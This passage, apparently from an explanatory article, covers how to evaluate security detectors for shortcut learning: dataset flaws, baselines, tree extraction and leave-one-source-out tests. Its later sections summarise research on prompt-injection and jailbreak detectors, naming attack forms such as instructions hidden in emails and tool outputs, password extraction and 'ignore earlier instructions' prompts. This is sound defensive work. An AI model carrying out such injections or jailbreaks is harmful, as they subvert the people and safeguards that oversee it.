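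Flood and colleagues later found that every denial-of-service attack in CICIDS2017 targeted the Apache web server's default page. As a result, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in about 97% of the attack flows, and no benign flow had a reply of that size. The researchers compared LUCID, a neural network with 100 inputs per flow, with a standard tree-based model that used only two size totals and the duration. Recall was 99.88% for LUCID and 99.85% for the simpler model. When they removed failed connections, the simpler model made no errors. An attack on a page of a different size could give the simpler model quite different inputs. Flood and colleagues claim only that this test can't justify LUCID's complexity, not that LUCID is a bad detector.

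They found suspect design choices in all seven datasets they studied, which cover more than 65 types of attack. In UNSW-NB15, another popular benchmark, two features separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy: the protocol and a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. Neither has any apparent connection with how the attacks work.

Researchers have known about these faults for years but still use the data. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) is another critical review of CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. By March 2024, the paper that introduced CICIDS2017 had 3,264 citations. In 2026, *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* used the dataset to compare combinations of models. A shared benchmark is still useful for comparing methods, as long as nobody treats 99.5% accuracy on it as a forecast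 for a real network.

### Detectors that recognise packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide their code, and software companies use them to protect intellectual property. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reported that in three years of files from a security company's customers, about 75% of the malware and up to half of the benign files were packed.

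The researchers first trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked benign programs. It raised many false alarms on packed benign programs, which suggests that it had learned to recognise packing. When they then trained a classifier on benign files from one set of packers and malicious files from another, it classified new files by their packer, regardless of the files' contents.

Commercial products made a similar mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 ordinary Windows 10 programs with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Six of the engines there used machine learning on features of the file alone, and at least five of the six flagged 553 of the programs. Many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal, so their detectors may learn this bias from the labels. The five-product rule behind the EMBER2024 labels would not remove an error that the products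 share. The engines may have improved since 2020, but anyone using such labels should check some packed benign files.

When Aghakhani and colleagues varied the training data by adding benign files from the same packers as the malware, both error rates stayed relatively low, because most packers leave some information about the original program intact. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) also found that detectors using only the file's contents could recognise malware protected with off-the-shelf packers. But detection did not extend reliably to new packers. When Aghakhani's team left one packer out of training, the false-positive rate on files from that packer was 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. The team also wrote a packer that encrypted the whole program. Even after training on files packed with it, the classifier couldn't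 tell benign files from malicious ones.

A different kind of model has not solved the problem. Kalapala and Zhang (2026), in *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, converted programs into images and trained a neural network on them. Adding packed benign files at first helped the network recognise harmless programs, but its results then became unstable. It did well only on packers it had seen in training and failed on others. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on diverse packers could handle many unseen ones, but those models had the easier task of detecting packing. A detector can recognise an unfamiliar packer's output as packed without being able to tell whether the program inside is malicious.

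Balancing the data may also just lead the detector to use another shortcut. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, built six datasets of 8,792 files each. Half of each dataset was packed malware, and the benign half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. To see what each model used, they fitted a small decision tree to imitate its classifications. With no packed benign files, the top feature in four of five runs was a string of bytes that a common Microsoft compiler produces. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, because packing had hidden it. Once the benign half included packed files, the models relied on bytes from digital certificates instead, even when every file was packed.

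Mohammed and Zhang report the same pattern with a second type of model. However, on the first mix, the top features and importance scores they print for this model are identical to the first model's in all five runs, so that part of the replication needs checking. Certificates are more meaningful than compiler traces, since malware authors may find valid ones harder to get. But the presence of certificate bytes doesn't show that a certificate is valid.

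### Auditing the data

The audit starts with a count. For every example, the evaluator records the source, label, tool, date and attack type, then tabulates each of the others against the label. Suppose the login company has put together this training set:

| Source | Benign sessions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters logs, January to March | 58,000 | 40 |
| Branch-office logs, January to March | 2,000 | 60 |
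| Staged attacks, one tool | 0 | 1,500 |
| Decoy server on the internet | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 60,000 | 2,000 |

A detector that recognised only the source could call everything in the first two rows benign and everything in the last two malicious. It would catch 1,900 of the 2,000 attacks with no false alarms, a recall of 95%, which is better than the 90% the company requires for ordinary logins. In use, every session comes through the company's own login system, so this detector would catch no attacks.

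Two warning signs are a source that supplies only one label and a detector that does little better than predicting the label from the source alone. Here only 100 attacks come from sources that also supply benign sessions, and recall on those 100 is more informative than recall on all 2,000. The audit also shows that one tool accounts for 75% of the attacks and that all the benign sessions come from three winter months. As a rough guide, if one tool or one month supplies more than half of the examples of an attack type, the detector may have learned to recognize the tool or the month instead of the attack.

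The next step is to check for near-duplicates, before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the company held out a random fifth of the staged attacks, the test set would contain about 100 attacks from each of the three configurations, and the training set would contain about 400 near-copies of them. Flood and colleagues found millions of near-duplicate flows in the intrusion datasets. *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* warns that models trained on images of malware may fit near-duplicates and file size instead of the malware's structure.

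An ordinary hash finds exact copies. For files that differ slightly, engineers can use a similarity hash such as TLSH, which gives similar files similar values. For logins, they can group sessions whose features match after rounding. Each group must then go entirely into training or entirely into testing. If recall drops clearly when the groups stay together, the earlier result came partly from memorisation. The evaluator shouldn't delete every repeat, because real users log in the same way day after day, and a test with only one copy of each routine session would give the wrong false-positive rate.

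To find out whether the detector can recognise a source from its features, which the table can't show, the evaluator trains a second model on the same features to predict the source instead of the label. The evaluator does this separately for benign examples and attacks, because otherwise the model could predict the source by detecting the attacks. With two equally common sources, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the features clearly identify the source, and the detector can use them wherever the source predicts the label. Aghakhani and colleagues ran a version of this check by training a model to identify the packer. Its precision and recall were above 99.99% for every packer, and the detector trained on separate sets of packers did use that information.

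If every source has the same share of attacks, a high score for the source model matters less, because knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. If the shares differ, engineers can remove features that obviously identify the source, such as addresses and timestamps, and train the source model again. They may need to repeat this several times, since other features often carry the same information.

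The last check compares the training data with live traffic. The evaluator takes a few thousand recent sessions from the live system, mixes them with as many benign training sessions, and trains a model to tell the two sets apart. The live sessions don't need labels, because only about one in 10,000 is an attack. An AUC near 0.5 on held-out sessions means the model can't distinguish the two sets, while 0.9 means the live traffic is unlike the detector's training data.

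A low AUC doesn't rule out missing states. The old gateway carries 0.02% of sessions, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about one, and leaving the gateway out of the training data would barely change the AUC. The company should count sessions by state in its full logs and compare the counts with those in the training set. It should also compare the attack tools and methods in the training data with those in its incident records. A method that appears in the records but not in the training data is a reason to collect more data before training.

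### When real attack data is scarce

A company whose training data fails this audit may have no better data to use. Network traffic contains private information, so few organisations can publish theirs, and labelling real traffic correctly is difficult. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes scarcity as a long-recognised obstacle to research. It notes that many new datasets have been published recently, but many of them remain largely unknown and unanalysed. More datasets don't necessarily bring more variety. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* cites a finding that most datasets come from specific domains, such as academic networks, and often fail to represent commercial or industrial networks.

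Synthetic data, the usual remedy, can have faults that come from its creators' choices, as CICIDS2017 did. People make it by running attacks on a test network or by generating examples with software, so it is easy to share and its creators control the labels. Arp and colleagues describe another case, a 119-minute recording of the Mirai malware spreading on a network of three PCs and nine internet-connected devices. All benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes. The team compared Kitsune, a neural-network detector that computes 115 features per packet, with a simple method that flagged any ten-second window with an unusually high or low number of packets. The simple method did better at low false-positive rates, so the recording was too easy to show whether the neural network was worth using.

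Synthetic data works better when it fills a specific gap. Arp and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce sampling bias, but caution that removing the bias entirely is often impossible. The login company could stage attacks through the old gateway, using several tools and many settings, as Engelen and colleagues recommend for each type of attack. It should run them through the real login system during normal working hours, so that the detector can't infer the label from the time or the route.

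Aghakhani and colleagues created more than 340,000 files by running benign and malicious programs through the same set of packers, which removed the link between packer and label. A classifier trained on varied packers did well on those packers. But a classifier trained on all of them missed 41.98% of the malicious files when tested on packed files collected from real use.

If the detector misses a well-staged attack, it has a real gap, but if it catches one, the catch may depend on something about the staging. The company should therefore use synthetic attacks mainly for training and for finding weaknesses, and keep the 100 real attacks from its own logs for measuring recall. Because that sample is small, a detector that caught 90 of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 82% to 95%, and the range would be wider if some of the attacks came from the same attacker.

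## Finding out which signals the detector relies on

An audit of the training data can reveal which shortcuts a detector could learn, but an evaluator has to test the trained model to find out which ones it uses.

### How a shortcut forms

Training rewards any signal that separates attacks from benign activity in the examples, whether or not it has anything to do with malice. Suppose that in the login company's examples, 95% of attacks and 0.1% of benign sessions come from a device the account has never used before. The tool that staged the attacks also reports an outdated browser version, which happens to appear in the same percentages of attacks and benign sessions. A detector that uses only the device and one that uses only the browser version would both have 95% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, in training and on any test set from the same sources, so nothing in the training process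 favours the better one.

They would fail differently in use. If only 5% of real attackers have the outdated browser, the browser detector's recall drops to 5%. The device detector may still catch most attacks, but it raises 3,000 extra false alarms on the day 3,000 employees first log in from new laptops.

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) examined published network models for problems such as shortcut learning, which is a model's reliance on signals like the browser version. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined a related problem. A training process is underspecified if the data doesn't determine which of several equally accurate models it will produce. D'Amour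 and colleagues found evidence of this in every application they studied. In stress tests, which put models in conditions that the ordinary test doesn't cover, equally accurate models performed differently from one another.

An evaluator can train the same detector several times with different random settings and try each copy on a new kind of attack. If recall varies widely between copies, say from 40% to 90%, the ordinary test isn't enough to predict how the detector will behave in use. If the copies all score about the same, they may still rely on the same shortcut.

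Shortcuts also get into commercial products. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes a highly accurate, already deployed antivirus engine whose model strongly associated certain character sequences with benign files. Such a sequence doesn't make a file harmless, so the association created a blind spot. Hoffman compares the general problem to an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. He suggests that if a vendor keeps retraining a model on its clients' data, mainly to improve accuracy or reduce false positives, the model may pick up such an association without anyone noticing.

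### Baselines that ignore malice

The easiest test for shortcuts is to train a simple model on signals unrelated to malice, then compare its score with the detector's. If the scores are close, the detector's score isn't evidence that it has learned anything beyond those signals.

Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, did this for Android malware. They ran six detectors that analyse an app's files without running it:

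- Drebin and RevealDroid use lists of properties, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls.
- MamaDroid and MalScan use graphs of how the app's functions call one another.
- InterpretDL converts the app's code into an image, and DetectBERT processes it as text.

Tegegn and Rubin's main dataset contained 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, half of them malicious. All came from Google Play, which avoids the problem of benign and malicious apps coming from different stores. They kept only one version of each app and labeled the apps using much the same antivirus thresholds as EMBER2024. A second dataset paired 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare, a malware repository, with benign apps from the AndroZoo collection. In each of 18 experiments across the two datasets, they trained the detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two.

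Their baseline used only the names of the packages into which developers had grouped an app's code. For instance, code in App.OrderBuzz.Cache was represented by the name App.OrderBuzz. The baseline used the 1,000 most informative names and the same type of linear model as Drebin, which also used 1,000 features.

Drebin was the best detector overall, and the baseline's F1 was only about 5% lower on average. On Google Play apps from 2020 and 2021, the baseline did better than all six detectors, whose average F1 was 79.0%. The choice of years mattered more than the choice of detector. The average F1 on Google Play apps ranged from 65.1% to 93.5%, depending on the period. The detectors also made many of the same mistakes. In one of the hardest periods, Drebin and RevealDroid both misclassified 72.9% of the apps that at least one of them misclassified.

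Package names probably help identify malware because developers, including malware authors, reuse code. If so, the baseline has some value, much as a signature does, but a name doesn't affect what an app does. The experiment shows that a high F1 on this data is weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour, even after researchers have removed duplicates and matched the app stores. It doesn't prove that the six detectors rely on package names or anything equivalent. It is uncertain how far the result applies to other detectors, because 15 of the 25 public tools that Tegegn and Rubin considered did not run without substantial work.

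An even simpler baseline ranked apps only by size. In the VirusShare dataset, where benign apps averaged 17.5 MB and malicious ones 7.3 MB, it had an average precision of 72.3%. On Google Play apps it had 51.6%, where chance would give about 50%. The six detectors also generally did better on the VirusShare data, and their performance seemed to decline less over time. Between the first and second test years, their average recall fell from 80.3% to 67.4% on Google Play apps but only from 86.0% to 83.8% on VirusShare. Tegegn and Rubin suggest that the difference between sources was a strong enough signal to outweigh changes in the apps. A detector that relies on such a shortcut can therefore seem to hold up over time better than it really does.

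Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, tried simple models on 11 malware datasets. One such model, One-Rule, chooses a single feature and classifies every file by its value. Scores exceeded 99%, and the gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points. The researchers found that a few features dominated, apparently because some feature values vary so little in academic datasets. They don't claim that simple models are better. If the gap were in recall, a detector that caught 98% of attacks would miss two in 100, while one that caught 92.4% would miss seven or eight.

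One-Rule picks the feature that works best, which may be a real sign of malice, so its success shows only that the benchmark is easy. If a baseline limited to irrelevant signals succeeds, a high score on the benchmark doesn't show that a detector is detecting malware.

The login company could train a baseline on only the length of each log entry, the server that recorded it and the minute of the hour. If, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this baseline catches 60% of attacks and the detector catches 90%, up to two-thirds of the detector's success could come from irrelevant signals. If the baseline catches few attacks, the detector may still rely on irrelevant signals that nobody thought to include.

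### Removing a feature and retraining

When a feature looks suspicious, engineers can remove it, retrain the detector and see whether the score falls. Jacobs and colleagues did this with nPrintML, a system that turns the first five packets of a connection into 4,480 features, each representing one bit. nPrintML had an F1 of 0.999 on CICIDS2017.

The most important features in this dataset came from the time-to-live (TTL), the same router counter that helped separate benign from malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15. The attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside. Different operating systems also start the counter at different values. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts at 64, but the distributed denial-of-service attacks came from Windows 8.1, which starts at 128. The model could therefore separate the denial-of-service attacks from the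 rest using two bits of the counter.

Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and other prominent features step by step, retraining each time, until only the optional fields of one packet header remained. The F1 was still 0.990. They consider an unchanged score a strong sign of spurious correlations, particularly when there are many features, but someone still has to examine the features to confirm this. A large drop in the score shows that the removed feature carried information the others lacked, but that information might have been a legitimate sign of an attack.

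To find out whether nPrintML would work elsewhere, the team recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), and used alerts from Suricata, an intrusion detection system, as labels. The model's average F1 was 0.282 on a sample of about 4,000 connections. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and only 14.3% of the port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a computer offers. Most port scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to look for a missing second packet, but most scans on campus had a second packet. Some of the Suricata labels may be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

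Removing a shortcut can make a detector less accurate. Hoffman points out that spurious associations often help a model with ordinary inputs, so an antivirus model without them may miss more malware or flag more legitimate files. Engineers face the same problem when they bar a model from using signs that a file is benign. If the login detector's recall falls from 95% to 88% without the browser version, the company can't tell from the original test set whether it has lost anything useful, because some or all of those seven points may have come from recognising the staging tool.

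### Fitting a readable model to the detector's verdicts

Engineers can look for shortcuts they haven't thought of by fitting a small decision tree to the detector's verdicts, as Mohammed and Zhang did with their malware models. Jacobs and colleagues developed a tool for this called Trustee, which needs only the detector's verdicts and a dataset, preferably the one used for training. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

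1. Trustee runs the detector on the dataset and replaces each original label with the detector's verdict.
2. It draws a random 30% of the examples and trains a tree on part of them to reproduce the verdicts.
3. It tests the tree on the rest and adds extra copies of the examples where the tree and the detector disagree, so that later trees get more practice on them. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that matches the detector best.
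4. It cuts this tree down to the ten branches that handle the most examples.
5. It repeats the whole procedure ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity is how closely the tree's predictions match the detector's. Trustee optimizes the tree for fidelity rather than accuracy, because a tree that corrected the detector's mistakes would be a worse description of the detector.

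Jacobs and colleagues tried Trustee on a neural network that identifies traffic passing through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. The model's developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. The model took the first 784 bytes of each session as input, but Trustee's decision tree reproduced all its classifications on the test data with only three decisions, on bytes 43, 47 and 49.

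None of the three bytes had anything to do with whether the traffic used a VPN. All the ordinary recordings began with an extra header from the local network, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked it, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups. Byte 49 was usually a protocol number in VPN traffic but part of a computer's hardware address in ordinary traffic. The researchers couldn't tell this from the tree alone and had to go back to the raw recordings.

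Later work used Trustee to improve the data as well as to criticise a model. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which describes a platform for collecting network data, extracted trees from four models and found that the top parts were identical. All four models relied on TTL, because almost every computer that generated benign traffic on the UCSB network had the same TTL value. The team collected new data, but the next trees relied on another apparent shortcut, the amount of data that one side of a connection initially offered to accept. After another round of collection, the team saw no obvious shortcuts but noted that closer scrutiny might lead to further improvements.

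A tree that needs only two or three features may mean that the detector has found a shortcut, or that the task is so simple that a written rule would do. Someone who knows the network has to decide which. Jacobs and colleagues stress that one shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but that a model may be untrustworthy even if no shortcut is found. They examined only models whose code and data were public, so the number of failures they found is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

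### Changing one property at a time

The most direct test uses pairs of inputs that differ only in a property that shouldn't matter. If the detector's verdict changes, that property must have caused it. This test usually takes more work than the others because engineers have to create realistic inputs, sometimes by rerunning attacks.

The login company could stage 500 attacks twice, once with the tool's outdated browser version and once with a current one. Suppose the results are:

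| | Flagged with the current version | Missed with the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the outdated version | 205 | 275 |
| Missed with the outdated version | 5 | 15 |

Recall falls from 96% to 42%, and the browser version alone changes the verdict in 280 of the 500 pairs. The company should run the same test on benign sessions, since the detector may also raise false alarms for employees who haven't updated their browsers.

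Changing a single property can miss a shortcut that has substitutes. Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes from the VPN tree in the VPN samples so that they resembled ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. In fact, its score didn't change at all, and it got worse only when the team altered longer stretches of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
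|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

When the first 128 bytes, only about a sixth of the input, were altered, the network's average recall was 55.5%, little better than chance. However, altering so many bytes may also have destroyed some legitimate information, so this result is less conclusive than a comparison that left that information intact.

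Jacobs and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison with Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker read a server's memory. They trained a standard tree-based model on CICIDS2017, and it identified Heartbleed perfectly in the ordinary test, which contained as few as three examples of the attack. In all the recorded attacks, the connection had stayed open between messages. They then ran 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server had leaked data. The model identified none of them as Heartbleed. The leak doesn't depend on whether the connection stays open, so the model hadn't learned to recognise the attack itself.

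Paired tests cover only the properties that someone thinks to change. Hoffman notes that developers can't try every combination of inputs that might deceive a model, because there can be astronomically many. A test of the antivirus engine would have found the blind spot only if it had included the right character sequences. Readable trees and feature removal can help engineers choose which properties to vary.

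### When an explanation misleads

Explanations can vary from one run to the next. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from the Heartbleed model without the final selection step, most agreed well with the others, but a few agreed on only about 80% of inputs. An evaluator who extracted only one tree could have gotten one of those few. Choosing the most typical tree reduces this risk, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet prove an extracted tree isn't misleading.

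Other common tools, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a single verdict. They can help an analyst investigate an alarm, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that the overall picture of the detector depends on which verdicts the analyst examines. In the netUnicorn experiments, the LIME and SHAP results were consistent with the detector using TTL as a shortcut, but the researchers did not consider them enough to confirm it.

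A decision tree that closely matches a detector can still give the wrong reasons for its decisions. The first rule in the Heartbleed tree identified the attack by whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. A security expert would probably approve of this rule, because a server that leaks its memory sends back more data than it should. The rule would also have caught the 1,000 new attacks, which had similar packet sizes, but the model identified none of them. The tree's fidelity of 0.99 measured how well it matched the model on data from the original recordings. The model evidently also depended on other features, such as the total time between the server's packets, which was much shorter in the new attacks.

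An explanation can also be correct and still give false confidence. If the login company extracts a tree that first checks whether the device is new, most security experts would find that sensible, since thieves often use stolen passwords on their own computers. But even if the tree describes the detector perfectly, the company can't learn from it how many false alarms to expect when employees get new laptops, or how many attacks the detector would miss if intruders worked through employees' own infected computers.

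## Testing on sources and attack types left out of training

To find out how its detector handles new laptops or unfamiliar intruders, the login company has to test it on cases unlike those it trained on. But engineers usually set aside a random fifth of the examples for testing, so each source makes up about the same share of the training and test data.

A random split therefore wouldn't expose the detector from the data audit that recognises only a session's source. The detector would still catch about 95% of the test attacks, and a larger random test set would only measure that rate more precisely. Cross-validation, in which engineers divide the data into several parts and test on each in turn, has the same weakness if each part is a random mix of all the sources.

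### How to leave data out

A leave-one-source-out test keeps each source entirely out of training once:

1. List the sources, and merge any that share an origin or contain near-copies of each other's examples.
2. Set aside every example from one source, benign and malicious.
3. Train the detector from scratch on the other sources. Choose its features and settings again too, without looking at the source left out.
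4. Choose the threshold on benign examples from the other sources, using examples that the detector didn't train on.
5. Run the detector on the source left out, and record recall and the false-positive rate separately.
6. Return that source to the training data and repeat the process with the next one.

Engineers shouldn't adjust the threshold to suit the source left out, because in real use they would have no labelled examples from a new source. Suppose a random split gives the login detector a recall of 97% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and leaving out one source at a time gives these results:

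| Source left out | Attacks caught | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters logs | 30 of 40 | 75% | 3% |
| Branch-office logs | 42 of 60 | 70% | 0.4% |
| Staged attacks | 600 of 1,500 | 40% | no benign sessions |
| Decoy server | 100 of 400 | 25% | no benign sessions |

Recall on the staged attacks falls to 40%, so the detector depended heavily on having seen the tool before. The headquarters result is harder to interpret because leaving out that source removes 97% of the benign sessions, and the 3% false-positive rate may only mean that the remaining 2,000 are too few to learn from. The branch-office result is closest to a change the company might face, such as opening another office. The false-positive rate there is four times the target, which would mean 3,000 extra false alarms a day if that rate applied to all logins.

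A leave-one-attack-type-out test follows the same steps, except that engineers set aside only one type of attack and still train on benign data from every source. To test on an outside dataset, they train once on all their own data and then run the detector on data that another team collected.

| Test | Left out of training | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the examples | Performance on more data from the same sources |
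| Leave-one-source-out | Everything from one source | Performance on data from a new place or process |
| Leave-one-attack-type-out | All attacks of one type | Recall on a kind of attack that is new to the detector |
| Outside dataset | Another team's whole dataset | Performance when sources, attacks and collection methods change together |

Testing on an outside dataset may come closest to what a vendor's new customer experiences. But if the detector fails, the evaluator can't tell which difference from the training data caused the failure.

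The unit to leave out should match the change the company expects. If it plans to open offices, it should leave out one office at a time, and if it worries about new attack tools, one tool at a time. If the unit is too small, near-copies of the test examples remain in the training data. *PIDS-Bench* avoids this by grouping each prompt with its paraphrases and disguised versions before splitting the data, so that the whole group lands in the same part. The obvious unit can also be the wrong one. Liu compared prompt-injection detectors on attacks they had and hadn't seen, and found that where a detector worked depended on the form of its training inputs, not on overlap in the attack texts. A team whose detector will screen calendar entries would therefore learn more by leaving out all calendar entries than by leaving out particular attack phrases.

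Outside test sets also need an audit. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three, one of which takes its attacks from one dataset and its harmless prompts from another, NotInject, whose prompts are full of words typical of injections. This is a demanding test of false positives, but a detector's score could partly reflect differences between the two datasets.

### Prompt detectors tested on new datasets

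In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the leave-one-source-out test to malicious prompts, treating each dataset as a source. He combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and openly harmful requests. The benign prompts included ordinary questions and office emails. Two datasets used the same password game, so he merged them and left out each of the resulting 17 sources in turn.

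Fomin's detectors used activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. He recorded these at the end of the user's message and trained a logistic regression on them, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score. He repeated this with four language models:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets left out | Gap in points |
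|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that a random benign prompt outscored a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of that increase may come from how Fomin calculated AUC. He pooled the scores for all 17 datasets, which came from 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.6 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

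Accuracy on each dataset, which doesn't depend on this pooling, also fell. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare results when the model had trained on data from the same source with results when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two tests used different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
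|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is a collection of real office emails, all benign, so the detector's accuracy on it is one minus the false-positive rate. That rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. A likely reason is that most of the other emails in the benchmark contained attacks, which left few examples of harmless email in the training data.

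Results also varied between language models in ways that cross-validation did not predict. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B detector caught none.

Leaving out whole categories instead of single datasets lowered average accuracy by a further 2.6 points. Most of the drop came from harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so training on one had improved accuracy on the other. Recall also differed widely within categories, which a test by category alone would have hidden.

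Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, and the paper appeared at a workshop, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference. His benchmark also makes shortcuts unusually useful. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a detector can often predict the label by recognising the dataset. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because accuracy still differed by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of labels.

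### Measuring which features survive

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A model trained on these features correctly identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

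He then measured how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset left the training data:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
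| Contains an email header | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.10 |

The email header predicted attacks mainly because of dataset B, so Fomin would call it a shortcut. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) counted as shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma. For Llama, the share rose from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. A genuine sign of an attack can also have low retention if it occurs in only one dataset, because it would lose its weight when that dataset is removed.

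Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features made up for them, much as they did when Jacobs and colleagues removed features from their network model. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified caused the gap.

He also tried seven ways of closing it, without exhaustive tuning, and none changed average accuracy by more than two points:

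- Penalising the detector when a second model could recognise the dataset from its internal features gained 0.4 points, but the results varied between runs.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lost 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent.
- Two ways of giving small datasets more weight lost 1.0 and 0.5 points, and balancing the attack categories lost 0.8.
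- Balancing benign and malicious prompts made almost no difference.
- Removing the 22 shortcut features from the Gemma detector gained 0.7 points.

Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset probably also carry information about attacks. If so, engineers can't simply delete the dataset information and keep the attack information.

### Comparison with existing guard models

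Fomin compared his Llama detector with two Meta products at equal false-positive rates, each time training his detector without the test dataset. Prompt Guard 2 detects injections and jailbreaks, while Llama Guard mainly detects harmful content in conversations.

| Recall on | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Fomin's detector (0.4%) | Llama Guard (3.0%) | Fomin's detector (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
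| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in emails and documents | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

In Fomin's own figures, Prompt Guard 2 is well ahead of his detector on indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, although he writes that his detector leads both Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard at matched rates. His detector does better than Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests. It can also process tool calls, which neither product could represent, and it caught 87.9% of tool-call attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.0%. Fomin couldn't leave datasets out of Meta's training, so the products may have had an advantage on any test prompts that were in their training data.

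A general language model used as a judge was very sensitive to its instructions. Its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the prompt, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

### Leaving out one type of attack

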